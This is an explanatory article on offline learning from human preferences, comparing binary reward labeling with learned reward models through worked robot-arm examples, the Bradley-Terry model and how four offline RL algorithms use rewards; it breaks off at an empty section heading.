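# Reward labeling and reward modeling in offline learning from preferences

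## What is being distinguished, and the background it needs

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behavior, using only human comparisons to determine what counts as acting well. An annotator watches two short recordings and marks the better one. Most algorithms that learn from such recordings, though, need a numerical reward for every step. Reward labeling and reward modeling are two ways of deriving these rewards from the comparisons. Xu, Zhu and colleagues drew the contrast between the two terms in *Optimal Reward Labeling* (2024). The best-known use of human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune large language models.

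Suppose a laboratory has recorded 1,000 clips of a robot arm carrying cups across a table, each 20 steps long. An annotator has compared 50 pairs of clips without using any clip twice, so 100 clips have been judged and 900 have not. The arm is too expensive to risk in further trials, so the engineers want to learn a better way of carrying cups from the recordings alone. Each of the 20,000 recorded steps should have a numerical reward, but the only feedback the engineers have is the 50 comparisons.

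### States, rewards and values

The *state* is the situation at one step, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the cup. The *action* is the command sent to the motors. A state and the action taken in it form a *state-action pair*, and rewards are assigned to these pairs. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a given state, it either always chooses the same action or draws one at random with given probabilities.

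The aim is a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards it receives, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 on three successive steps give a return of 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.46.

Many algorithms use a *value function* Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The value of a step should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). In the example, the best continuation after the first step is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the value of the first step should be 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.4, which is again 1.46. If the current estimate is 1.0, it is 0.46 too low, and training shrinks that gap. The reward r comes from a recorded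 step, but the maximum is taken over every action available in the next state, including actions the arm never tried there.

### Learning without further trials

In *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024) define *offline reinforcement learning* as learning a policy from a fixed dataset without further input from the environment. They are concerned with fields such as healthcare and robotics, where trying out actions would be too expensive or unethical.

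The main difficulty is distribution mismatch. An earlier policy produced the recordings, and a better policy may reach situations that the earlier one rarely or never did. *Coverage* is how well the dataset represents the state-action pairs that a given policy would visit. Where coverage is poor, value estimates may be badly wrong, and offline learning allows no new trials to correct them. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

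The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means assigning lower values to actions when the dataset has little evidence about them. Suppose the recordings contain 400 slow turns with an average value of 1.2 and two fast turns with an average value of 1.5. One simple pessimistic rule subtracts 1/√n from an average over n records. The slow turn then scores 1.15 and the fast turn about 0.79, so the algorithm chooses the slow turn. Practical algorithms achieve the same effect in quite different ways. Xu and colleagues describe some that learn a model of the environment and train inside it, some that keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data, and others that learn values without a model of the environment.

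### From comparisons to probabilities

All of this requires rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write them down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A suitable reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation may well lead to behavior that scores highly but isn't what people wanted. People find it easier to compare clips of two attempts and say which is better. Xu and colleagues call the preferred clip *chosen* and the other *rejected*. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs with the annotator's verdicts.

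A formula has to connect the verdicts with rewards. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let G(A) be the sum of the rewards over all steps of clip A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))),

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A))), the S-shaped sigmoid function of the difference between the two sums. If clip A adds up to 3 and clip B to 2, the annotator prefers A with probability 0.73. If the sums are equal, the probability is one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the sums with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

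The formula does not determine the individual rewards. It depends only on the difference between the two clips' reward sums, so sums of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, and adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction as long as the clips have equal length. Where the reward falls within a clip doesn't matter either. A total of 3 over 20 steps may come from the final step alone or from 0.15 at every step.

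That second freedom can do harm. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risky action leads to a good state in 10% of cases and a bad state in 90%, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state and is better on average. The example's small dataset has four comparisons, and the clip that wins three of them is one in which the risky action led to the good state. Because the summed reward credits every step of a winning clip, the risky action gets a higher fitted reward than the safe one. The paper's method makes the reward of a step depend on what happened later in the clip, then averages over the outcomes that are likely according to the recorded data. The problem arises before any choice between labeling and modeling. Xu and colleagues also start from a probability that depends on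 the difference in summed rewards, although they allow any increasing function in place of the sigmoid.

### The two-step pipeline

The standard procedure first fits a reward function to the comparisons, then trains a policy on the rewards the function predicts. Earlier work, which Christiano and colleagues credit, had applied it to small problems. They brought it to deep neural networks and to tasks such as Atari games and simulated robots.

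Their system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the predicted reward. The second showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behavior, and the person typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The third fitted the reward function to all the judgments collected so far.

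Fitting minimizes the cross-entropy loss. When the person prefers one clip, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the function assigned to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the function gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.73, and 1.31 if it gave 0.27. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip, and the database omits pairs that the person could not compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. People still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, and without this assumption a single mistake could change the fitted rewards a lot.

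In the original setting of reward modeling, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward function had to supply rewards for the rest. A learned reward function was necessary there because the policy kept reaching new situations where no one had given feedback.

The setting was also online. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward. If the policy found behavior that the reward function wrongly scored high, a human could see clips of it and give feedback that corrected the function. With a fixed dataset, no new feedback is available to correct the reward function's errors about unrecorded behavior, so those errors remain.

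### Labeling and modeling

Xu and colleagues distinguish reward modeling from reward labeling. Reward modeling, as they define it, aims to infer rewards for state-action pairs that are not in the preference dataset, while reward labeling concentrates on "interpreting the rewards for the state actions inside the preference dataset." They hold that an offline learner does not need reward modeling. Once the recorded pairs have reward labels, any standard offline algorithm can learn from them, and such an algorithm already treats pairs outside the data pessimistically.

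Reward modeling and reward labeling can both look for rewards that make the annotator's preferences as probable as possible. Reward modeling does this by adjusting the weights of a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns a reward. Reward labeling instead adjusts the rewards directly, one for each step of each compared clip, within fixed limits such as −1 and 1. For the robot arm, this means choosing 2,000 numbers without using a network.

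A labeler produces a list of rewards for the recorded steps. The list has an entry for step 7 of a certain clip, but none for the same movement with the cup a centimeter further to the left. A reward model returns a number for that movement too, and for throwing the cup at the wall, but one can't tell from the number alone whether any evidence supports it.

The first version of the paper called the labeling method optimal reward labeling. The last version calls it *binary reward labeling* (BRL), since the method gives +1 to every step of a chosen clip and −1 to every step of a rejected one. The later name is less likely to mislead, because "optimal" referred only to how well the labels fit the verdicts when each pair of clips has a single verdict. It did not mean that the labels come close to the true rewards, and Xu and colleagues state that one cannot recover those from preferences.

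When the same state-action pair occurs in two clips, which is called *overlap*, a list of labels can give it two different rewards, whereas a reward model, as a function of state and action, must give it the same reward each time. Xu and colleagues expect overlap to be rare in continuous control, where an arm hardly ever returns to exactly the same position with exactly the same command, and in language model data, where annotators typically see two different answers to each prompt. Without overlap, they argue, requiring the labels to come from a reward model doesn't change the best attainable fit. That holds if the model can return any number at any recorded pair. In practice, neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a trained model will give almost the same reward to two almost identical movements, one in a chosen clip and one in a rejected clip, while a binary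 labeler will give them opposite rewards.

### Inside and outside the dataset

The contrast between "inside" and "outside" the dataset has to cover three sets of state-action pairs: those in the preference dataset, those that appear only in recordings nobody compared, and those that appear in no recording. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, every recorded clip belongs to a comparison, so the second set is empty. The laboratory with the robot arm, like many real ones, also has clips that nobody compared, 900 in its case. Gao and colleagues treat this as the usual situation, with a small preference dataset next to a far larger unlabeled one, because people's judgments cost more than recordings do.

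| State-action pairs | In the robot example | Reward labeling | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compared clips | 2,000 | Assigns each a number from the verdicts | Fits its function to the verdicts |
| Recorded but never compared (*unlabeled data*) | 18,000 | Has no verdict to work from | Predicts a number for each |
| Never recorded | Everything else the arm could do | Leaves them to the policy learner | Predicts a number if the policy learner asks for one |

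Binary labeling only has to work on the compared clips. It assigns +1 to chosen clips and −1 to rejected ones, so it gives no label to an uncompared clip, which is neither. Engineers who use only binary labels can discard the uncompared clips, which make up 90% of the recordings in the example, or label them by some additional rule. A reward model must work on the uncompared clips if the engineers are to gain anything from them.

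Whether unrecorded pairs need rewards depends on the algorithm that learns the policy. The value calculation described earlier takes its reward from a recorded step, even though it also compares actions that are not in the data. An algorithm that first learns a model of the environment and then trains the policy in that model generates unrecorded pairs and needs a reward for each. If it receives only a list of labels, it fits a reward function to them, so the policy learner still predicts rewards beyond the data at this later stage.

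"Never recorded" is also a matter of degree. If states and actions are continuous, almost every step of a new policy differs at least slightly from every recorded step, so strictly speaking it was never recorded. That is true both of a cup a millimeter off a recorded path and of a cup in mid-air, but a reward model's predictions deserve far more trust in the first case than in the second.

### Two meanings of "reward labeling"

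The literature also uses "reward labeling" in another, probably more common, sense. Gao and colleagues divide offline preference-based learning into two phases, reward learning and reward labeling. The first phase fits a reward model to the small preference dataset. The second uses this model to assign a reward to each recorded step in the large unlabeled dataset, after which any offline algorithm can train on the result. Reward labeling in this sense is a step within reward modeling, while for Xu and colleagues it is the alternative to reward modeling. When a paper credits its results to "reward labeling", a reader needs to check which sense it means, since in Gao and colleagues' sense the results support using a trained reward model.

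The second usage shows, as the plain contrast does not, that a reward model can serve purely as a labeler. Xu and colleagues use one this way in their baseline. They fit a reward model to the preference dataset, use it to label that same dataset, and give the labels to a standard offline algorithm. The model could return a reward for any state-action pair, but here it only labels recorded ones and is not needed afterward. Comparing this baseline with binary labels can therefore show which set of rewards for the same recorded pairs works better for a policy learner, but not whether reward models predict well for unrecorded pairs, because the baseline never uses those predictions.

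### Transduction and induction

Statistical learning theory has had a similar contrast for half a century. *Induction* derives a general rule from examples and then applies it to new cases, while *transduction* goes directly from the examples to answers about particular cases known in advance. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) credits the idea to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik and cites a 1974 work by him and Alexey Chervonenkis. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) also names Vapnik as the first to state it explicitly.

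*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) describes transduction as "inference from particular to particular." *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) studies a version in which the learner receives the unlabeled points before learning begins and has to label only those points. A familiar example of transduction is the nearest-neighbor method, which classifies a new handwritten digit by finding the most similar digit in a labeled collection and copying its label.

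Vapnik preferred transduction because someone who needs a few particular answers should not first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for all cases. Xu and colleagues argue similarly that the policy learner needs rewards only at the recorded steps, so a reward function for every conceivable step is more than the task requires.

Estimating values directly, without first estimating a function, does not guarantee better answers, and the results of early experiments were mixed. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston presented an algorithm that does this for given test points and reported that it can be more accurate than the usual two-step approach. Gammerman and colleagues trained a transductive method on 800 handwritten digits to tell a 2 from a 7. On a small test set of 100 digits, it made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the standard inductive method made one error. They attribute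 the extra errors to having designed their method to give well-founded statements of confidence.

The analogy fits the robot's uncompared clips best. Their 18,000 steps are known points without answers, and the task is to fill in the answers from a limited number of judgments. Qu and colleagues use Vapnik's term this way when they spread known rewards across a graph to similar recorded steps. Binary labeling of compared clips fits a little less well, because it only distributes the judgment on a whole clip over that clip's steps and infers nothing about new points.

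A well-known objection to the distinction is that a transductive method that can make a prediction for any single new point already implicitly defines a rule. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) raise this point in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* and conclude that, for plain predictions, the real difference is practical and lies in whether one extracts the rule and stores it. The objection applies to spreading rewards to similar steps, since one could add any new movement to the graph and read off its reward. It does not apply to binary labeling, which gives no reward, even implicitly, to a movement outside the compared clips, because no annotator has judged it. For the laboratory, the practical difference would show when another 500 clips of the arm arrive. A stored reward model can score them the same afternoon, though perhaps badly if the arm has been doing something new, while binary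 labels have to wait for an annotator.

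## The mathematics of the labels that best fit a preference dataset

Xu and colleagues derive the labels +1 and −1 as the solution of an optimization problem. Their short derivation shows how much of the result comes from the annotator's verdicts and how much from the assumptions.

### The problem and its solution

Suppose a dataset has n pairs of clips and every clip has H steps. For the robot arm, n = 50 and H = 20. For pair i, let dᵢ be the sum of the labels in the chosen clip minus the sum of the labels in the rejected clip. A loss function ℓ converts this difference into a penalty, which gets smaller as the difference grows. The cross-entropy loss of the Bradley-Terry model is ℓ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)), but any decreasing function will do. Definition 4.1 of the paper asks for the labels that

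minimize ℓ(d₁) + ℓ(d₂) + … + ℓ(dₙ), with every label between −1 and 1.

The definition gives the range as 0 to 1, but the rest of the paper uses −1 to 1, which is needed to get the labels +1 and −1.

Lemma 4.2 states that binary labels solve this problem when the data contain no overlap. The proof has four steps:

1. Without overlap, each label belongs to one step of one clip in one pair, so it affects only one term of the sum. One can therefore minimize each ℓ(dᵢ) on its own.
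2. Because ℓ decreases, minimizing ℓ(dᵢ) means making dᵢ as large as possible.
3. Raising the label of a chosen step by 0.1 raises dᵢ by 0.1, whatever the other labels are. A chosen label below 1 therefore always leaves room for improvement, and the best value is 1.
4. The labels of rejected steps enter dᵢ with a minus sign, so lowering them raises dᵢ, and the best value is −1.

The difference dᵢ then reaches its maximum of 2H. If ℓ is strictly decreasing, no other set of labels does equally well. (The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the minus sign for the rejected steps, but the result still holds.)

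The lemma's conditions on ℓ are weak enough to also cover the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability still rises with the difference, so +1 and −1 remain the best labels.

### What the limits contribute

Without the limits of −1 and 1, the problem has no solution. Multiplying all binary labels by ten raises every difference from 40 to 400 and lowers the loss, and each larger multiple lowers it further. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in reward models for language models, where Bradley-Terry training can push predicted probabilities toward 1. It adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the best-fitting difference in scores finite.

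The verdicts determine the signs of the labels, but their size depends on the engineers' choice of limit or penalty. If the engineers drop the limits and add 0.1 times the square of each label to the logistic loss, the best labels for a pair of 20-step clips are about +0.098 for each step of the chosen clip and −0.098 for each step of the other. The clips' totals then differ by 3.9, which gives the chosen clip a probability of 0.98. The labels have the same signs as before but are about a tenth as large.

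The limits also force every step of a clip to have the same label, because they apply to each step separately. If they applied only to the clip's total, say between −20 and 20, a chosen clip could have all 20 points in a single step and the fit would be just as good. An annotator's preference for a clip doesn't imply that all its steps were equally good.

The labels that fit best can be far from the true rewards. Suppose the total true rewards of two clips differ by 0.85, so that annotators prefer the better clip 70% of the time, and one annotator compares them. If she picks the better clip, her choice has a probability of 0.7 under the true rewards and almost 1 under binary labels, so the binary labels fit better by Definition 4.1. If she picks the worse clip, as happens in 30% of cases, the binary labels rank the worse clip higher and fit the dataset just as well. *What Does Preference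 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which reward a given dataset leads to, and treats whether that reward leads to good results later as a separate question.

### Disagreement between annotators

For 20-step clips, binary labels imply a difference of 40 between the two clips' summed rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that another annotator would prefer the rejected clip is then about 4 in a billion billion. This is implausibly low for human judgments, but data with only one judgment per pair can't disprove it.

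If seven of ten annotators prefer one clip to another, the best fit is a sigmoid output of 0.7, which requires the clips' summed labels to differ by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Spread evenly over the two clips' combined 40 steps, this difference gives each step of the preferred clip a label of about +0.02 and each step of the other about −0.02. A binary labeler that follows the majority would assign +1 and −1, which are almost fifty times as large.

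Another option is to average the binary labels over the ten verdicts. The preferred clip gets +1 seven times and −1 three times, for an average of 0.4.

| Annotators out of 10 who prefer the clip | Label per step, best sigmoid fit | Label per step, average of binary labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The averages describe the annotators poorly. A label of 0.4 implies a difference of 16, and therefore a chance of about one in nine million that someone prefers the other clip, although three of the ten annotators did. The best-fitting label, however, jumps from 0.05 to 1 when the tenth annotator agrees with the other nine, because the fit then keeps improving as the label grows, up to the limit of 1. A policy learner trained on these labels would be influenced almost entirely by the unanimous pairs.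 Averages rise in even steps and may well be the more useful signal, despite the worse fit.

Disagreement between annotators also provides information that unanimous labels lack. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. An annotator who always prefers the clip with the higher reward ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so a learner can't determine which action is better from any number of her labels. Averaging binary labels over all three comparisons gives +1 to the win, 0 to the safe result and −1 to the loss, which makes the two actions look equally good. A learner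 could infer the size of the win only from how often annotators disagree.

### State-action pairs that occur more than once

Lemma 4.2 excludes overlap because a repeated state-action pair affects several terms of the sum, and these terms may have opposite best labels. Suppose four clips of one step each have the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and B ≻ D. A only wins, so its best label is +1. C and D only lose, so their best label is −1. B loses once and wins twice, so its binary labels are −1, +1 and +1, which average 0.33.

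To find the best fit, call B's label b. The total loss is

log(1 + exp(b − 1)) + 2 · log(1 + exp(−b − 1)).

Raising b makes the first term larger and the second smaller, and the two effects balance at b ≈ 0.48. The average is therefore slightly worse than the best fit, with a loss of 0.882 compared with 0.877.

That closeness depends on the label limits. If labels may range from −5 to 5, the best label for B is about 0.35, while the average of −5, +5 and +5 is 1.67. With wider limits, a label near the middle of the range is enough for the sigmoid to give B's wins over C and D a probability near 1, so raising the label further barely improves the fit to those wins.

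Xu and colleagues remark that a state-action pair with several labels ends up with their mean, which is true if the learner minimizes the squared differences between its reward and the labels. But the paper's Definition 4.3, which describes how a learner fits a reward function to the labels, uses absolute differences, and these lead to the median. For B, a reward of 0.33, the mean of its labels, has absolute errors of 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, which sum to 2.67. A reward of +1 has errors of 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 2. The learner would therefore give B the same reward as A, even though A beat B. For a state-action pair with equally many wins and losses, every reward from −1 to 1 fits equally well by this measure.

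### Order across pairs of clips

Comparisons that share a clip complicate the lemma, but they also connect one pair with another. Suppose four new clips A, B, C and D have true returns of 10, 9, 2 and 1. The annotator compares A with B and C with D, which share no clip, and gets both right. Binary labeling gives +1 to the steps of A and C and −1 to those of B and D. C then ranks above B and level with A, although both have much higher returns.

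The comparisons allow this, because adding 100 to the returns of both C and D would change neither result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the equivalent result for language models, that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes no preference probability. The comparisons therefore don't determine the average return of each pair. Binary labeling always sets this average to zero, so it gives a pair of excellent clips the same two labels as a pair of terrible ones.

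Suppose the laboratory pairs its clips at random and the annotator never makes a mistake. Binary labels then put about 42% of comparisons between clips from different pairs in the right order and 8% in the wrong order, and tie the remaining 50%. To derive these figures, take one clip from each of two pairs. Half the time the annotator chose both or rejected both, so their labels are equal. Otherwise one was chosen and the other rejected, and the labels put them in the wrong order only if both clips in the chosen clip's pair are worse than both clips in the other pair. The chance of this is one in six, because the chosen clip's pair must contain the two worst of the four clips.

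More comparisons would help, but the number needed grows faster than the number of items being scored. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, where people compare the replies of competing language models, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each. Reward modeling typically has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, because each answer appears in just one. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N · log N comparisons. For the robot's 100 compared clips, that means several hundred, but the laboratory has only 50.

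Annotators can also choose their comparisons better. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* treats independent sampling of pairs as a limitation and builds a ranked list instead. The annotator places each new clip by binary search, comparing it with a clip in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The finished list gives a verdict for any two of its clips. For the four clips above, this gives six verdicts, and averaging each clip's binary labels gives 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. The order is now right, but the labels no longer show the large gap between B and C.

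A reward model with shared features can get the order right without any new comparison. Suppose the true return is 10 minus the number of milliliters spilled, and A spilled nothing, B one milliliter, C eight and D nine. A model that bases its rewards on spillage learns from both comparisons that spilling less is better. It then ranks B above C, which no annotator has done. This ranking is a prediction, even though B and C are both in the preference dataset. Generalization therefore matters within the dataset too, although the contrast between labeling and modeling seems to limit it to unrecorded behavior.

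The features limit how good the prediction can be. If A and B show the arm carrying metal cups while C and D show it with paper cups, we can't tell from the verdicts whether the material matters, and the prediction depends on the model's design. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network's rewards approach the true ones up to a constant as comparisons accumulate, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as n to the power −k, where n is the number of comparisons. For one typical setting of the smoothness conditions, k is 2/(2 + f) with f features. Halving the bound then takes four times as many comparisons with two features, and 2¹⁰¹ times as many with 200. This is a worst-case bound, and networks may do much better, but the theorem guarantees little for a laboratory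 with 50 comparisons.

### Credit among the steps of one clip

The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside a clip. Suppose the arm carries a cup smoothly for all 20 steps of one clip. In another, it knocks the cup against a shelf at step 12 but carries it smoothly for the other 19 steps. The annotator prefers the first clip. Binary labeling then gives −1 to every step of the second clip, although only the knock deserves it and the other 19 steps were as good as any in the first clip.

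A model that treats all smooth steps as alike must give them the same reward, g. If the knock's reward is k, the chosen clip totals 20g and the rejected clip totals 19g + k. The 19 smooth steps cancel, leaving a difference of g − k. The best fit within the reward limits is therefore +1 for a smooth step and −1 for the knock, which identifies the step at fault from a single comparison.

Pooling binary labels over similar steps also ranks smooth steps above the knock. The smooth steps have twenty labels of +1 and nineteen of −1, an average of 0.03, while the knock's label is −1. The gap is about half as wide as in the preference fit. With either loss, the correction comes from treating similar steps alike. Neither loss can separate the effects of things that always occur together. If every clip with a knock also began with a fast lift, the lift would explain the preferences equally well.

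### Fitting a model to labels or to preferences

Some offline algorithms fit a reward function even when the data already has reward labels. Xu and colleagues ask whether such a learner arrives at the same reward function as one that fits the preferences directly. The first learner minimizes the absolute error between its rewards and the binary labels (Definition 4.3). The second minimizes the sum of the losses ℓ(dᵢ), with dᵢ computed from the function's rewards (Definition 4.4). Theorem 4.5 gives three cases in which the two learners agree.

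All three follow from the same algebra. If the function's rewards r are between −1 and 1, the absolute error is 1 − r on a chosen step and 1 + r on a rejected one. Over the 2H steps of a pair, these errors sum to 2H − dᵢ. The first learner therefore minimizes the sum of 2H − dᵢ over all pairs, and the second minimizes the sum of ℓ(dᵢ). Both sums decrease as the differences dᵢ grow, but they weight the differences differently.

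In the first case, there is no overlap, and both sums are smallest when every dᵢ equals 2H. This happens only with rewards of +1 on all chosen steps and −1 on all rejected ones. If the reward function is not flexible enough to produce these values, the two fits can differ widely even without overlap. Suppose the laboratory has three pairs of clips, each with one slow and one fast movement, and no state-action pair occurs twice. The annotator prefers the slow clip in two pairs and the fast clip in the third. The reward function looks only at speed and gives every slow step a reward w and every fast step −w. Fitting it to the binary labels gives w = 1, the highest possible value. Fitting it to the preferences with the sigmoid gives w ≈ 0.017, at which the model gives the slow clip a probability of two thirds.

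In the second case, the loss is linear, such as ℓ(d) = −d. The two sums then differ only by a constant, so the learners agree exactly, with or without overlap and however rigid the function is. But a linear loss doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. It pushes each adjustable reward to one of its limits according to the majority of verdicts. In the earlier example with overlap, it would give B a reward of +1. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't lead to a linear loss.

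The third case concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the function's weights. For a single pair, both learners adjust the weights in the same direction, to increase dᵢ, but by different amounts. The learner with binary labels scales every step by 1, while the sigmoid learner scales each step by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong verdict, which is 0.05 for a pair with a difference of 3 and 0.95 for one with a difference of −3.

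Training adds up the gradients of many pairs, so learners that agree on the direction for each pair but weight the pairs differently can still move in opposite directions. In the example with slow and fast clips, suppose w has reached 0.075, so the slow clip leads by 3 in every pair. The two pairs in which the annotator preferred the slow clip push w up, and the third pushes it down. With equal weights, the net push is 2 − 1 = 1, and w rises. With the sigmoid's weights, it is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.85, and w falls. If all differences are zero at first, all pairs have the same weight, so the learners' first steps are parallel.

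Theorem A.3 extends the comparison to Q-learning, in which the learner adjusts a value function and has no separate reward function. A value function implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′) for each recorded step, which is the value of the step minus the discounted value of the best continuation. With this implied reward in place of r, the algebra and its limits are the same. A value function also links neighboring steps. Raising the value of step 8 raises that step's implied reward, but it can lower the implied reward of step 7, which leads to step 8.

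Whether it is better to train a model on labels or on preferences is an empirical question, and Sun and colleagues tested a similar one on language models. Their alternative to Bradley-Terry training ignores which answers were paired. It gives each answer a binary label, winner or loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. The classifier's loss isn't the absolute error of Definition 4.3, however. If each answer is compared with a randomly chosen one, its chance of winning rises with its true reward, so a classifier that learns this chance also ranks the answers correctly.

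The team used an existing reward model as the annotator and varied its error rate from 5% to 38%. To evaluate each trained model, they had it select the best of 500 answers, then scored its choice with the annotating model. Bradley-Terry training did better when the error rate was below 10%, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they did better overall. Ignoring the pairing therefore need not hurt performance once a model pools the labels. However, the simulated annotator's errors depended on the reward difference through a sigmoid, and human errors may follow a different pattern.

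### The constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons between equally long clips can't show whether a learner's rewards are all too high or too low by the same constant, even if the learner gets every comparison right. If every attempt at the task also has the same length, the constant is harmless because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when attempts can end early. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which an agent moves across a grid and gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. A path of 5 steps has a return of −5 and a detour of 15 steps has a return of −15, so the agent should take the shorter path. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to +5 and +15. The agent now does best by never reaching the goal, although no comparison of equally long clips has changed. In the group's experiments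 on grid tasks that end at a goal, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically unless they added a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences.

Binary labeling sets the constant by convention. Labels of 2 and 0, or of 0 and −2, give the same difference of 40 between 20-step clips as +1 and −1, so all three fit the preferences equally well. They can still reward different behavior. Suppose the robot's task ends when the cup is on the tray, and the steps after that count as zero. With labels of 2 and 0, the arm can never gain by finishing, because every further step is worth zero or more, while with 0 and −2 it can never lose by finishing, because every further step is worth zero or less. With +1 and −1, it gains by continuing while its movements resemble chosen clips and by ending the task when they resemble rejected ones.

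A comparison can determine the constant only if the two clips contain different numbers of rewarded steps. If one clip ends after 5 steps and the other runs for 20, adding a constant c to each step's reward adds 5c to the first clip's return and 20c to the second's, so the predicted preference depends on c. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that added pairs of clips to the preference data to reduce this ambiguity. With the extra pairs, the rewards learned from summed returns led to near-optimal behavior more often in all of the paper's datasets.

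## When a learner needs rewards for state-actions nobody recorded

A list of reward labels has no entry for a state-action that was never recorded. How much this matters depends on which state-actions the policy learner needs rewards for. Xu and colleagues tried their labels with four standard offline algorithms. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) learn values directly from the recordings. MOPO and COMBO first learn a model of the environment, then train the policy partly on steps that this model generates.

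### Where the four algorithms use rewards

IQL learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and a value V(s) for each state. For a recorded step with reward r that leads to state s′, it moves

Q(s, a) toward r + γ · V(s′).

Implicit Q-learning fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions by minimizing the squared gap between Q and V, weighted by τ where Q is higher than V and by 1 − τ where it is lower. Because τ is above one half, V is closer to the values of the better recorded actions than a plain average would be. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))). Training never uses the value of an action that is missing from the data.

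CQL does use such values. It moves

Q(s, a) toward r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where the current policy picks a′, possibly an action that nobody tried in s′. To keep the values of untried actions from growing too high, CQL adds a penalty to the loss for each recorded step,

α · (log Σ exp Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all actions available in s. Minimizing the penalty lowers high values in general and raises the value of the recorded action. The reward r still comes from a recorded step, so CQL can work from a list of labels.

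MOPO can't. Its environment model takes a state and an action and generates the next state, the policy picks another action there, and so on for a few steps. Each generated step needs a reward, for which MOPO uses

r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is a fitted reward function and u measures how uncertain the environment model is. COMBO also trains on generated steps but leaves their rewards alone. It adds a penalty that lowers Q on generated steps and raises it on recorded ones.

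| Algorithm | Steps that need a reward | What extrapolates beyond the recordings | Form of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Recorded | The value and policy networks, in new states | Imitates recorded actions only |
| CQL | Recorded | The value function, for untried actions | Lowers the values of untried actions |
| MOPO | Recorded and generated | The fitted reward function, environment model and value function | Lowers uncertain rewards |
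| COMBO | Recorded and generated | The fitted reward function, environment model and value function | Lowers values on generated steps |

When given binary labels, MOPO and COMBO fit r̂ to them, and Theorem 4.5 lists the cases in which this agrees with fitting r̂ to the preferences. MOPO's penalty protects against only some of the errors in r̂. The environment model may have very little uncertainty about where a fast lift takes the cup, even though the label for fast lifts comes from a single verdict.

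### A choice with one untried action

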